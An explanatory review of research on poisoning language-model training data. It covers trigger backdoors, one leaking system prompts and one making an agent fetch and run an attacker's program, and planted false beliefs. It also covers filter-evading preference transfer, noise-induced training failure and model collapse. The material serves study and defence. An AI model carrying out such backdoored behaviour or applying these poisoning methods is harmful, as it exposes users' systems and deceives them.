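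Three of the four attacks used a trigger. The first made the model write gibberish, and after post-training it still worked on up to 100% of prompts. The second made the model repeat the text it had been given, which could expose a company's confidential instructions. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, it extracted more text than a hand-written attack did from clean models. The third was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, but it did not survive post-training. The poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones, although the trigger often made their answers incoherent.

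When Zhang and colleagues used less of the gibberish poison, the backdoor remained clearly effective at 0.001% of the training data (1 million tokens) but not at 0.0001% (100,000 tokens). This roughly agrees with the later experiment by Souly and colleagues, in which about 168,000 poisoned tokens (100 documents) were too few and 420,000 (250 documents) were enough. However, Zhang's team trained every model on 100 billion tokens, so their results alone can't show whether the backdoor's success depended on the number of poisoned tokens or their share of the data. The models had also completed only 5% of a full training run, which may be why they failed to learn the harder behaviour.

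In an experiment from October 2026, Hu, Hu and colleagues added reinforcement learning, the third step of post-training (*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*). They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and then trained them to operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor was meant to make a model download and run a program from the attacker's server. One trigger was a string of characters that never occurs in ordinary text. The other was any file path that contained a particular company's name, and a user might mention such a path without suspecting anything.

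The team gave each model 32 attempts at every request and counted the attack as successful if the harmful command appeared at least once. With 0.1% poison, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of requests to the largest model when the trigger was a file path, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string hidden in material accompanying an unrelated task. A user who makes a request only once is in less danger than these figures suggest, because a 92.7% success rate over 32 attempts implies only that a single attempt succeeds at least about 8% of the time on average. But an attacker who can reach many users may need only one success.

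Larger models were more vulnerable. With the file-path trigger, the success rate was 13.1% for the smallest model and 51.9% for the middle one. But models of all three sizes were trained on the same amount of text, so the comparison doesn't account for the extra clean data that a larger model would normally get. Hu and colleagues expect commercial models to be at least as vulnerable, but confirming this would take a far larger training budget than theirs.

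The success rate dropped steeply when the team reduced the dose. In the largest model, the rare-string backdoor succeeded on 20.0% of requests with about 500,000 poisoned documents and on only 1.4% with 2,500. Those 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that made the 13-billion-parameter models write gibberish. A more complicated behaviour therefore seems to need much more poison to survive post-training. The figures for low doses are rough, because the team trained only one model at each dose, and in a run with 20 times as much poison the backdoor succeeded less often, on 0.8% of requests.

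### General capability

Souly and colleagues weren't testing whether a few documents can degrade a whole model, and their results give that idea little support. As in other backdoor experiments, they wanted the model to work normally until the trigger appeared. Poison Fountain and some press reports have nonetheless used the 250-document result to suggest that a few documents are enough to degrade the whole model.

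When the trigger was absent, the models' text had low perplexity whether they had been trained on 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. This rules out obvious gibberish but not a small loss of accuracy, since a fluent wrong answer can also have low perplexity. The team didn't run standard capability tests on the 72 models, and all of them had been trained on some poison, so there was no clean model for comparison. In theory, so little poison should have almost no effect on clean text. Under the ideal learner's bound, 250 poisoned documents could raise the largest model's perplexity on such text by at most 0.00016%.

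Other experiments did include such comparisons. The table shows average scores on standard multiple-choice tests of science, everyday reasoning and similar skills. Each row uses a different set of tests, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Experiment | Clean comparison model | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, Pythia (6.9 billion parameters), poison added late in pretraining | 59.0% | 59.0% |
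| Hu and colleagues, 4-billion-parameter models, 0.1% poison in pretraining | 58.3% | 58.5% |
| Souly and colleagues, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), poison added in fine-tuning | 49.7% | 66.0% |

The first two rows show no loss. Zhang and colleagues likewise found no significant difference between their poisoned and clean models. The result from Hu and colleagues is the strongest evidence of these, because their models were trained on some 100 million poisoned tokens, over 200 times as many as in the 250 documents. These results fit the theoretical estimate for poison that a model can recognise.

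The Llama scores look strange because fine-tuning itself damaged the model. Before fine-tuning, it averaged 85% on the same three tests. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples without poison cut this to 49.7%, while fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, cut it to 66.0%. Souly and colleagues attribute part of the drop to format, since the tests were multiple-choice and the training examples all had free-form answers. The poisoned model may have done better because its training data were more varied. The gap between the two fine-tuned models is uncertain, since the study tested only one poisoned model, on 100 questions per test. But comparing the poisoned model only with the original would make the poison seem responsible for a 19-point fall, even though fine-tuning without poison caused a larger one.

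### False beliefs without a trigger

The fourth attack by Zhang and colleagues had no trigger, which makes it closer to what a campaign might try. They wrote conversations in which the assistant always gave the same answer to a given comparison. Half of the 100 comparisons were between rival products, such as two brands of printer. The other half were factual, and the assistant answered them falsely, for instance by saying that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest.

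After post-training, the models consistently leaned towards the planted answers, even when the question used new wording. The team measured this by checking whether a model gave the planted answer a higher probability than the alternative, not by counting the answers it wrote. Any user who asked about one of these comparisons could be affected.

The amount of poison was large for such narrow subjects. It made up 0.1% of the training data, or 100 million tokens, which is at least a million tokens per comparison if the team divided them evenly. For the printers, that is probably far more than all the clean text that directly compares the two brands, which makes this an example of the rare-topic case from the previous section.

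In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack by planting false medical information in a popular training dataset. Even a small amount produced models that could endanger patients, according to a summary by AHRQ PSNet (2025), a US government site on patient safety.

*Data Poisoning a Threat to Medical LLMs*, a trade-press account of the work, concludes that developers need to check medical models with more than conventional benchmarks. Alber and colleagues propose an algorithm that compares a model's statements with a knowledge graph, which is a database of relationships between medical concepts. A developer could use it to catch a false claim about a treatment even if the model's test scores looked normal.

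This experiment supports the claim that a small amount of poisoned data can change a model's answers about a subject. It doesn't show that the same data would make the model worse at programming or law. How far the result applies to other attacks depends on how narrow a subject the false statements covered.

### Poison that filters could not find

Most of the poison described so far contains something a careful filter could look for, such as a strange phrase, a suspicious command or a false statement. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tried to make poison without any such sign. They instructed one AI model, the teacher, to admire a particular target (Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom) and to answer briefly. The teacher then answered thousands of everyday requests unrelated to the target, such as converting a temperature or explaining a technical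 term.

The team discarded every answer that contained a word associated with the target or in which another AI model detected any favourable sentiment. They fine-tuned other models, the students, on the remaining answers, then asked them 50 variations of "Name your favourite...". The students named the target far more often than models trained on answers from a teacher without the instruction, which almost never named it. This worked even when the teacher and the student came from different companies.

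The team then tried 11 ways of removing the poison before training. In one, an AI model that knew the target and how the attack worked searched the data for suspicious examples. In another, an AI model reworded every answer. The table shows how often GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, named the target after fine-tuning on the treated data. The first column shows a control in which the team removed a tenth of the examples at random.

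| Target | Random removal | Informed AI filter | Rewriting every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |

Rewriting weakened all four attacks and nearly stopped the one for Stalin, but the other three targets were still common answers. The AI filters and the word-frequency filters each flagged at most 6% of the poisoned examples in this data, about the same share as they wrongly flagged in clean data. The same methods caught most of the older attacks the team used for comparison. Even a classifier trained on samples of the actual poison stopped only the Stalin attack.

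Nobody knows exactly what carries the preference from teacher to student. Draganov and colleagues suggest that all language models learn similar links between wording styles and subjects, so a slight slant across thousands of answers can point to a target that no single answer mentions. This would explain why open-ended requests, such as asking for a story, carried the preference better than requests with only one or two reasonable answers, and why filters that remove individual suspicious examples find little to remove.

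Checking the finished model worked better in the simplest case. When the team asked the students directly about their preferences, an AI judge noticed something odd in every test, compared with 30% of tests on a clean model. The check was much less reliable when the attack made the preference appear only after a trigger.

The attack would be hard to carry out through the open web. In the main runs, the team poisoned every example in the fine-tuning set, and developers usually assemble such data privately. The team didn't test the method in pretraining, and they changed the models' opinions, not their abilities. *Phantom Transfer* shows that good filters can miss poison, but it doesn't show that undetectable poison can make a model less capable.

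### Why the count mattered in one case and the share in the other

Draganov and colleagues also varied the amount of clean data, and their result seems to contradict the 250-document experiment. A training set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples had about the same effect as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, because the poison share was 40% in both sets.

The two results are compatible because the clean data had different effects. In the 250-document experiment, clean text never contained the trigger, so adding more of it didn't counteract the poison. *Phantom Transfer* changed the answers to ordinary questions, which clean examples also teach a model to answer. Each clean example therefore counteracted the poison a little, and the team had to add more poison as the amount of clean data grew. In the terms of the previous section, *s* was 100% at every dataset size in the first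 experiment and about 40% in both *Phantom Transfer* training sets.

This explanation fits the results, but researchers have yet to test it by running both kinds of attack on the same model and data. The evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters is also stronger than the evidence that their share matters. Souly and colleagues varied the clean data more than 20-fold in pretraining and 100-fold in fine-tuning. The comparison by Draganov and colleagues covered only a doubling, with one student model and one target.

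The explanation also doesn't account for forgetting. Clean training gradually weakened the German backdoor, even though the clean text never contained the trigger. In those runs all the poison came first, so no later examples reinforced the backdoor. When the poison is scattered through the data, as in the main 250-document runs, poisoned examples keep appearing until training ends.

A backdoor would hardly help a campaign to make models write worse code for everybody, because ordinary users would never type the trigger. The 250-document figure therefore gives almost no indication of how much faulty code such a campaign would need.

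## Training experiments that measure general loss of quality

Experiments on general loss of quality compare models trained on bad data with matching models trained on clean data, usually by how well each predicts clean text. Four teams published such experiments in 2025 and 2026, mostly using far more bad data than backdoor experiments do. Most of their models kept learning, but less efficiently than on clean text. Some training runs broke down completely.

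The bad data in these experiments was easy to recognise. It consisted of random tokens, blanked-out words, or passages that turned into gibberish or French after a string of strange characters. The faulty code that Poison Fountain supplies looks much more like good text, so these results apply to it only indirectly.

### Junk as missing text

Ru and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters on 8 billion tokens of web text, to which they added passages of random tokens at levels of 1%, 5% and 20%. Adding 5% raised the loss by only 0.2%, and adding 20% raised the loss on clean text by only about 1%. If the clean loss was around 3 nats, the 1% increase is 0.03 nats, well below the ideal learner's per-token bound of 0.22 nats. No run broke down, and the loss kept falling throughout training.

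The noise had no clear effect on the models' usefulness either. On the four text-classification tests mentioned earlier, the models trained with 1%, 5% and 20% random noise had average scores within about half a point of the clean model's, and some scored slightly higher. The margins of error on individual tests were often larger than these differences. The noisy models predicted scientific papers and Wikipedia articles better than the clean model, but were worse at predicting the kind of web text they had trained on.

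The length of training probably made the noise look less harmful than it would be for a commercial developer. Each model was trained on about 197 billion tokens, so the clean model went through its 8 billion tokens about 25 times. With 20% noise, a model still went through the clean text about 20 times, and the five fewer passes probably made little difference. Noise would do more harm to a model trained on most pages only once.

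In *Scaling Laws Revisited*, Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025) trained small eight-layer language models on 100 million, 1 billion or 10 billion tokens of web text, showing each model every passage once. They replaced half of the tokens with random ones in 10% to 50% of the passages. They trained three models for each combination of data size and corruption level, including clean versions, for a total of 63 runs.

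To describe the results, they added a term for data quality to the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues:

loss = E + B/(D^β × Q^γ)

D is the number of training tokens and Q is the share of passages left intact. E includes the effect of model size, because all these models were the same size. The best fit had E = 3.44, B = 1,441.5, β = 0.396 and γ = 0.401. The table shows how many nats the corruption adds to the loss, according to this formula.

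| Training tokens | 10% of passages corrupted | 50% of passages corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.042 | 0.314 |
| 1 billion | 0.017 | 0.126 |
| 10 billion | 0.007 | 0.051 |

The same level of corruption does less damage when the training set is larger. At 10 billion tokens, corrupting half the passages raises the loss by about 1.4%.

The formula also shows how much clean text the corrupted data was worth. Subramanyam and colleagues note that γ is well below 1 and conclude that the effective amount of data falls more slowly than its quality. But γ alone doesn't determine the effective amount, because the formula also raises D to a power. The bottom of the fraction can be rewritten as

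D^β × Q^γ = (D × Q^(γ/β))^β

so the effective amount of data is D × Q^(γ/β). For text, γ/β is 1.01, which means the effective amount falls almost exactly in line with the share of intact passages. A training set with half of its passages corrupted was worth about half as much clean text. The corrupted passages taught the models almost nothing, but they did no further harm.

The team also trained models of about 133 million parameters to translate English into German. In the corrupted sentence pairs, they blanked out half of the tokens instead of replacing them with random ones, and these pairs kept some value. γ/β was 0.69, so a training set with half of its pairs corrupted was worth about 62% of a clean one, and a corrupted pair was worth roughly a quarter of an intact one. The team suggests that the remaining words still showed how the two languages correspond, whereas random tokens in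 ordinary text could mislead the model about which words belong together.

These results agree with the theoretical estimate for recognisable junk, which does harm mainly by displacing clean text. If 10% of passages were corrupted, a developer would need about 11% more text, with the same share of corrupted passages, to make up for them. If compute grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, it grows by 11% in about 24 days.

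### How the damage grows with the share

Halder and colleagues measured how the damage changes with the poison share ε. Their main experiments used models of 135, 388, 490 and 774 million parameters, trained on 8.7 to 16.5 billion tokens of web text. They paired each poisoned model with a clean one of the same size, trained on the same number of tokens with the same schedule, and tested both on clean text that neither had seen.

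The poison resembled the kind used in backdoor attacks. Each poisoned passage was a short chat in which the user's message contained a trigger, a fixed string of unusual characters. In one version the assistant answered with random characters, and in the other with a French translation of the opening of an English document. But the team made poison a larger share of the training data than backdoor experiments do, and they measured how the model handled ordinary text without the trigger.

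With both kinds of poison, the perplexity on clean text rose roughly as a power law, Δ ≈ Cε^a. Taking logarithms gives

ln Δ = ln C + *a* ln ε

so the results lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic plot. The slope is *a*, and C sets the height of the line.

Both numbers changed during training, and the exponent moved in the direction the team's theory predicts. It began near 1, then fell in the smaller models and rose above 1 in the larger ones.

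With the gibberish poison, both the exponent *a* and C were higher in larger models at the end of training, so whether larger models suffer more depends on the share of poison. As an invented example, suppose a small model has C = 1 and *a* = 0.8, and a large one has C = 2 and *a* = 1.1. At 20% poison, perplexity rises by 28% in the small model and 34% in the large one. At 1%, it rises by 2.5% in the small model and 1.3% in the large one. The increases are equal at about 10% poison, and below that the large model's is smaller. If the trend continued to leading models, it could favour their developers at the small shares that a volunteer campaign might reach.

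The trend with size is uncertain, though, because the larger models had less training relative to their size. The team's rule for training length gave the 135-million-parameter model about 64 tokens per parameter and the 774-million-parameter model about 21. Since the exponent also changes during training, this difference may account for some of the apparent effect of size.

Some of the damage might also come from the clean text that the poison displaced. The poisoned and clean models were trained on the same total number of tokens, so a poison share of 1% meant 1% less clean text. Under an ordinary scaling law, removing a small amount of clean text raises the loss in proportion to the amount removed, which by itself would give an exponent of 1. The quadratic rule discussed earlier leaves out this effect because it assumes that training reaches the best possible fit. Comparing models trained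 on equal amounts of clean text, as Ru and colleagues did, would separate the harm done by the poison from the harm done by the missing text.

The team also took its poison from a pool of 100,000 passages. When poison made up a large share of the training data, the models probably trained on the same gibberish many times, which makes it easier to memorise and may have used up more of their capacity. A developer who removed duplicates would have kept only one copy of each passage.

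### When training breaks down

Even if bad data raises loss only slightly on average, it could still make a training run fail. Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) studied this risk in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*. (This team, from the University of Oxford and Meta, is not the Zhang team that tested whether backdoors survive post-training.) A run diverges when its loss climbs and does not soon recover, which the team defined as staying more than 0.5 nats above its previous best for at least 600 steps. A rise of 0.5 nats multiplies perplexity by about 1.65, so a developer would be very unlikely to miss it.

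Chance plays a large part in divergence. The team shows four runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, all with 15% noise and differing only in their random seed, and two of them diverged. To estimate the probability of divergence, the team trained each configuration 20 times. With clean data, no run diverged at any model size.

The noise consisted of random tokens placed inside otherwise normal documents. The team began with a 540-million-parameter model and a noise share of 55%. They drew the noise from sets ranging from five tokens to all 200,000 in the model's vocabulary, and runs diverged more often when the set was smaller. The choice of the five tokens made little difference, even when the team compared very common tokens with tokens that never appeared in the clean text. Inserting noise between the original tokens caused more divergence than overwriting some of them.

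The team then used the most harmful combination, five tokens inserted between the original ones, to test models with 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters. Divergence became more common with more noise and in larger models, mainly because the larger models had more layers. Making the layers wider had little effect. The most fragile model, with 35 layers and 2.5 billion parameters, diverged in three of 20 runs (15%) with only 5% noise. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 38%.

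The results of Ru and colleagues look quite different from those of Zhang and colleagues, but the two experiments used different noise. Ru and colleagues drew most of theirs from the whole vocabulary and put it in separate passages, whereas Zhang and colleagues put a few repeated tokens inside every document. Ru and colleagues also measured average loss, which rose less when the noise came from a narrower range of tokens, while Zhang and colleagues measured breakdowns, which a narrower range made more likely. Both findings can be true, since predictable noise may do little damage in a run that finishes and still make a run more likely to fail. A handful of runs on a small model could also easily miss an occasional failure.

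The training settings made breakdowns more likely than in many commercial runs. The peak learning rate was 0.0185, which the team scaled down for wider models. The main layers of a model 2,048 units wide would have had a rate of roughly 0.0023, still about six times the rate that Halder and colleagues used for a model of the same width. On clean data, the 540-million-parameter models began to diverge at peak rates somewhat above 0.03, which is within about a factor of two of the rate used in the noise experiments.

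The team also used very little weight decay, a thousandth of what Halder and colleagues used. Weight decay helps keep training stable by pulling parameters towards zero. For the comparisons of noise types and model sizes, they followed a learning-rate schedule designed for 15 trillion tokens but stopped after 20,000 steps, or about 5 billion tokens. The learning rate therefore stayed close to its peak for most of each run. But because the runs stopped so early, the experiments could not detect breakdowns that would have happened later.

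A campaign would struggle to recreate this kind of noise because it would have to put meaningless tokens into most of the training documents, including pages on other people's websites. Pages made up mostly of a few repeated tokens would be easier to supply, but crude filters for repetition and symbols remove such pages.

### Telling noise from a high learning rate

When a training run diverges, the developer needs to know whether to clean the data or change the settings. Zhang and colleagues found a way to distinguish divergence caused by noisy data from divergence caused by an excessive learning rate. Their method uses attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token affects a language model's next prediction.

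For each pair of tokens, the model computes a score called an attention logit:

logit = (query · key) ÷ √*d*

The query and key are lists of numbers the model derives from the two tokens, and *d* is the length of each list. The model then turns the logits into weights that add up to 1, with each weight proportional to e raised to the logit. A token whose logit is 10 higher than another's therefore gets about 22,000 times as much weight. If the logits grow too large, nearly all the weight goes to a single token, which makes training unstable.

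The team recorded the largest logit in each run after 1,000 steps, about when the earliest divergences began. With a high learning rate as the cause, runs diverged only in configurations where the largest logit exceeded about 4,000. With noise as the cause, the threshold was about 1,800, and the largest logit never reached 4,000, even at noise levels that made every run fail. If a run diverges with a largest logit between 1,800 and 4,000, noise is therefore the more likely cause. Runs that failed because of noise also had smaller parameters than those that failed because of a high learning rate.

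The same thresholds held for models of 540 million, 1.5 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, and for a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. But the thresholds depend on the training procedure, so another developer would have to find the right values for its own models. An earlier study of high learning rates, for example, put the threshold at about 10,000, measured after 2,000 steps in longer runs. The test distinguishes only two of the many possible causes of a failed run, and it cannot show whether somebody added the noise deliberately.

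Crossing a threshold means that at least one of the 20 runs with the same settings failed, so a run that crosses it will not necessarily fail. The measurement is available after 1,000 steps, so a developer could still use it as an early warning and restart training from a saved version of the model, using cleaner data.

Another remedy, QK-layernorm, works without cleaning the data. It rescales the queries and keys before the model compares them, which keeps the logits from growing so large. In the 540-million-parameter models, it prevented every divergence, even at 70% noise, where all 20 runs had failed without it. Other researchers had already used it to stabilise a vision model with 22 billion parameters.

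Even among the runs that did not diverge, models trained with more noise were worse at predicting clean text. The team therefore recommends cleaning the data where possible and using QK-layernorm where cleaning isn't possible.

### What faulty code might do

None of these four teams trained models on subtly faulty code. Their results suggest that junk in the training data harms a model about as much as missing text would, but subtly faulty code could do more or less harm.

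It could be worth less because a wrong example has to be outweighed by correct ones. Subramanyam and colleagues work through a simple case from learning theory, in which a model sorts examples into two classes and a fraction η of the training labels are wrong at random. The useful amount of data is then

effective data = D × (1 − 2η)²

If 1% of labels are wrong, a dataset is about as useful as a clean one 96% as large, so a developer needs about 4% more data to compensate. If 10% are wrong, the developer needs 56% more. At 50%, the labels contain no information, and no amount of data would help. When errors are rare, each wrong label does about as much harm as removing four correct examples. These figures apply when errors are random and the learner corrects for them, so an attacker who chose the errors carefully might do more damage.

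But like the page with one wrong drug dose, a program with a single reversed comparison is mostly good training material. A model can still learn correct syntax, sensible variable names and the use of common libraries from it. A small model trained on little other code might even benefit from the file overall. A large model that has already learned those things would gain less from it, so the error would matter more. A poisoner could teach a model more bad habits by putting more errors in each program, but that would make the programs easier to detect.

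Faulty code is also diluted by less clean text than general poison is. Matching 1% of the GitHub code in Olmo 3's mixture would take about 4.1 billion tokens, or roughly 5 million pages of average length, compared with some 70 million pages for 1% of the whole mixture. The damage might then appear in the programs the model writes without noticeably changing its average loss.

An experiment would need at least three models: one trained on clean code, another on the same code with errors added to some files, and a third with those files removed. If the model trained on the faulty files did worse than the one trained without them, the errors harmed it. If it did better, the files were still worth including despite their errors. As well as measuring loss, the experiment would have to check whether the models' programs work and test skills other than coding.

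### How far the results extend to leading models

The table compares the experiments. The figures for Subramanyam and colleagues come from their fitted formula.

| Experiment | Models and training text | Bad data | Share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ru and colleagues | 124 million parameters; 8 billion tokens, read many times | Passages of random tokens | 1%, 5% and 20% of tokens | Loss up 0.2% at 5% and about 1% at 20%; no clear change in four classification tests |
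| Subramanyam and colleagues, text | Eight layers; 100 million to 10 billion tokens, read once | Passages with half of their tokens swapped for random ones | 10% to 50% of passages | At 10 billion tokens, loss up 0.2% at 10% and 1.4% at 50% |
| Subramanyam and colleagues, translation | About 133 million parameters; 500,000 to 2 million sentence pairs | Pairs with half of their tokens blanked out | 10% to 50% of pairs | At 50%, data worth about 62% of a clean set |
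| Halder and colleagues | 135 to 774 million parameters; 8.7 to 16.5 billion tokens | Chats with a trigger followed by gibberish or French | Larger than in backdoor experiments | Perplexity rises as a power of the share, with an exponent that depends on model size and training time |
| Zhang and colleagues | 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters; about 5 billion tokens | A few random tokens inserted throughout documents | 5% to 70% of tokens | 15% of runs fail at 5% noise in the 35-layer model; all runs fail at 70% in the 540-million-parameter model |

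The largest of these models had 5.2 billion parameters and was trained on only about one token per parameter, compared with about 185 for Olmo 3's largest model. The experiments therefore cover only the small end of the commercially relevant range.

For recognisable junk, extrapolation seems fairly safe because the main effect is simple. If junk merely takes the place of clean text, a developer can replace the lost text at any scale. Ten thousand junk pages of average length would displace about 8 million of Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion tokens, or 0.00014%. In the formula of Subramanyam and colleagues, the extra loss from a fixed share of junk also shrinks by a factor of about 2.5 for each tenfold increase in the training set. That doesn't mean large developers can ignore junk, because each further reduction in loss also takes more text as the training set grows. The extra text needed to make up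 for a fixed share of junk therefore stays the same percentage of the training set.

Developers could find it harder to replace the lost text if good text ran short. Earlier research that Subramanyam and colleagues cite found diminishing returns from reusing a small clean dataset, so the value of strict filtering depends on how much compute the developer has. A developer with little clean text might do better to keep some flawed pages than to train repeatedly on a small, clean collection.

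The risk of failed runs is harder to extrapolate. Large models often have many more than 35 layers, so the trend that Zhang and colleagues found might mean that even a small share of the wrong kind of noise puts them at risk of diverging. But Zhang and colleagues used settings that were unusually prone to divergence, and QK-layernorm removed the problem where they tried it. Mixture-of-experts models, a common design for large systems, diverged about as often as ordinary models with the same number of active parameters. A developer would notice a failed run and lose time and compute, but would not release the broken model.

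The power law is the least reliable guide to a small campaign, because it may not hold at the small shares that volunteers could supply. Measuring the damage directly at those shares would require many repeated runs, because differences between random seeds could easily be larger than the damage.

Most of these results also measure loss rather than skill at tasks. The main exception is the set of classification tests by Ru and colleagues, but those are much easier than writing software or solving a long mathematical problem. None of the teams put its poisoned models through full post-training. A small rise in pretraining loss could disappear at that stage or leave the model with a weakness that appears only on demanding tasks.

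## Training on model-generated text over several generations

In each of these experiments, the researchers trained a model on bad data only once. Supporters of poisoning campaigns often argue that the damage compounds, because a poisoned model helps fill the web with bad text, the next model learns from that text and writes worse text, and so on. If that were true, even a small amount of poisoned data could eventually ruin AI models.

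The argument borrows from research on model collapse, the loss of quality observed when each generation of models is trained on the output of earlier ones. Some press coverage makes this sound inevitable. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, quote a Scientific American article claiming that AI-generated text, "even in small quantities, eventually becomes poisonous to the model being trained". Model collapse can happen without an attacker, and how it affects deliberate poison is a separate question.

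### Why refitting loses information

A normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and variance σ² can stand in for human writing. A second bell curve is fitted to *n* numbers drawn from the first, with the sample mean x̄ as its mean and the average squared distance from x̄ as its variance. A third is fitted in the same way to *n* numbers drawn only from the second.

The fitted variance tends to be too small because the sample mean lies closer to the sample than the true mean does:

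Σ(x − x̄)² = Σ(x − μ)² − *n*(x̄ − μ)²

The first term on the right has an expected value of *n*σ². The sample mean has a variance of σ²/*n*, so the second term has an expected value of σ². That leaves (*n* − 1)σ², and dividing by *n* gives

expected variance after one round = (1 − 1/*n*)σ²

expected variance after *t* rounds = (1 − 1/*n*)^*t* σ²

With 100 numbers per round, the expected variance is 99% of the original after one round, 50% after 69 and 37% after 100. With 10,000 numbers per round, the expected variance takes about 6,900 rounds to halve. The mean also drifts, because each fit carries over the sampling error of the previous one. The curve eventually becomes a narrow spike, typically about one original standard deviation from where it started.

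Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* when estimating the variance keeps its expected value at σ², but almost every run still collapses. Suppose each round multiplies the variance by either 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability. The average factor is 1, but a round at 1.5 and a round at 0.5 together leave only 75% of the variance. A few runs with very large variances keep the average constant while the variance in the rest shrinks towards zero. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that the single run is what matters in practice, since nobody can afford to train a large language model many times and average the results.

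Rare words disappear in a similar way. If a word is expected to appear once in the next sample, there is a 37% chance that it won't appear at all, and then no later model can learn it. If it is expected to appear ten times, the chance is about 0.005%. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally show in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) that the time models take to forget a word grows roughly in proportion to how often it occurred in the original text.

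A small dose of poison is also rare, so it is likely to disappear. In the simplest version of this process, an item's chance of eventually replacing all the others equals its original share. If 1% of the texts on a subject give a false answer and the rest give the true one, the false answer has a 99% chance of vanishing and a 1% chance of becoming the only answer.

### The experiment in *Nature*

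Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) gave the best-known warning about model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in *Nature*. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a Meta language model with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia articles, which cut its perplexity on such articles from 115 to 34. They then had the model generate the next 64 tokens after each 64-token passage, producing an artificial dataset as large as the original. They fine-tuned the next model on this dataset and repeated the process for nine generations.

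When later generations trained on none of the original text, perplexity on real articles rose by 20 to 28 points. Given a passage about church architecture, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, and trained for longer, performance fell only slightly.

The team's use of beam search to generate text probably sped up the loss. Beam search looks for a highly probable continuation instead of picking words at random according to their probabilities, so unusual wording was less likely to reach the next generation. But the decline had a limit in at least one version of the experiment. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that in the team's 2023 preprint, perplexity rose, fell back and then levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's.

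### Keeping the old data

Developers can keep their old training text when they train a new model. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared adding to the training data at each generation with replacing it. They pretrained language models of 9 million to 125 million parameters on a 470-million-token collection of simple children's stories. At each generation, the latest model wrote a new dataset of the same size, and the researchers trained a fresh model either on the new stories alone or on all the stories collected so far.

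Replacing the training data with model-written stories raised the loss on the original kind of story with each generation. Adding model-written stories to the existing data left the loss the same or slightly lower. Models still got worse, though more slowly, when the team replaced the data with a purely model-written set as large as the combined one, so the larger training set doesn't fully explain the difference.

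The team also proved a result for linear regression, in which each model supplies noisy predictions as training data for the next. If E is the first model's error, then after *n* generations

error when replacing data = E × *n*

error when adding data = E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... + 1/*n*²)

After ten generations, the error is 10 times the original if new data replace the old and 1.55 times if the data accumulate. With accumulation, the error never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the original. Each new generation's noise matters less because it affects a smaller share of the growing dataset.

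Although the error is bounded, adding nine batches of model output still raises it to 55% above E, whereas ten times as much real data would have cut it to about a tenth of E. In an experiment with image models, the error rose slowly even when data accumulated, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

### A small share that limits progress

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, argue that mixing in real data doesn't solve the problem. They too study linear regression, but ask whether more data keeps improving a model when a fixed share *p* of the data is synthetic. With *n* examples and *d* dimensions, the error is approximately

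error ≈ σ²*d*/*n* + *p*²*c*²

where σ² is the noise in the labels and *c*² measures how far the synthetic data differ from the real data. The first term shrinks as data are added, but the second doesn't, so the error can never fall below *p*²*c*².

A synthetic share of 1% can stop progress in this way, as the paper claims. If σ² and *c*² are both 1, the floor is 0.0001, and the two terms are equal at 10,000 examples per dimension. With a 10% share, the floor is 0.01, and the terms are equal at only 100 examples per dimension. A small share therefore matters only once the model is already very accurate. Improving the quality of the synthetic data lowers the floor.

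Dohmatob and colleagues count any data that differ from the real distribution as synthetic, so their result also applies to poison. However, the floor is present after one round of training and doesn't rise by itself. It also depends on the share of synthetic data, so a campaign would have to keep adding poison as training sets grew to keep the floor from falling. The *p*² term is another case of the quadratic rule that Halder and colleagues derive for poison, but results from their language models often didn't follow that rule.

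The evidence from language models is weaker than the theory. Dohmatob and colleagues trained language models on children's stories mixed with stories written by a 124-million-parameter model. With even moderate amounts of the synthetic stories, loss fell more slowly as training data increased. They expect the loss to stop falling eventually, but didn't observe this in the mixed-data runs.

### What counts as collapse

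Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether the error grows without limit over generations, while Dohmatob and colleagues ask whether extra data still helps, so both can be right. Schaeffer and colleagues reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse, which they grouped into three families. They judged how likely each kind of collapse is for large models pretrained on web text, assuming that developers keep real data, use growing datasets and improve their filters.

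| What counts as collapse | Example | Forecast by Schaeffer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Error on real data rises, either at all, catastrophically or without limit | Loss rises when Gerstgrasser and colleagues replace the data | No catastrophic or unlimited rise |
| Output changes shape: variety shrinks, rare material disappears, distinct kinds of text blur or unrealistic text appears | Late generations in the *Nature* experiment | Some rare material will be lost, but it is unclear how much or how fast |
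| Extra data helps less than it would if it were all real | The error floor found by Dohmatob and colleagues | Possible, but of unknown size |

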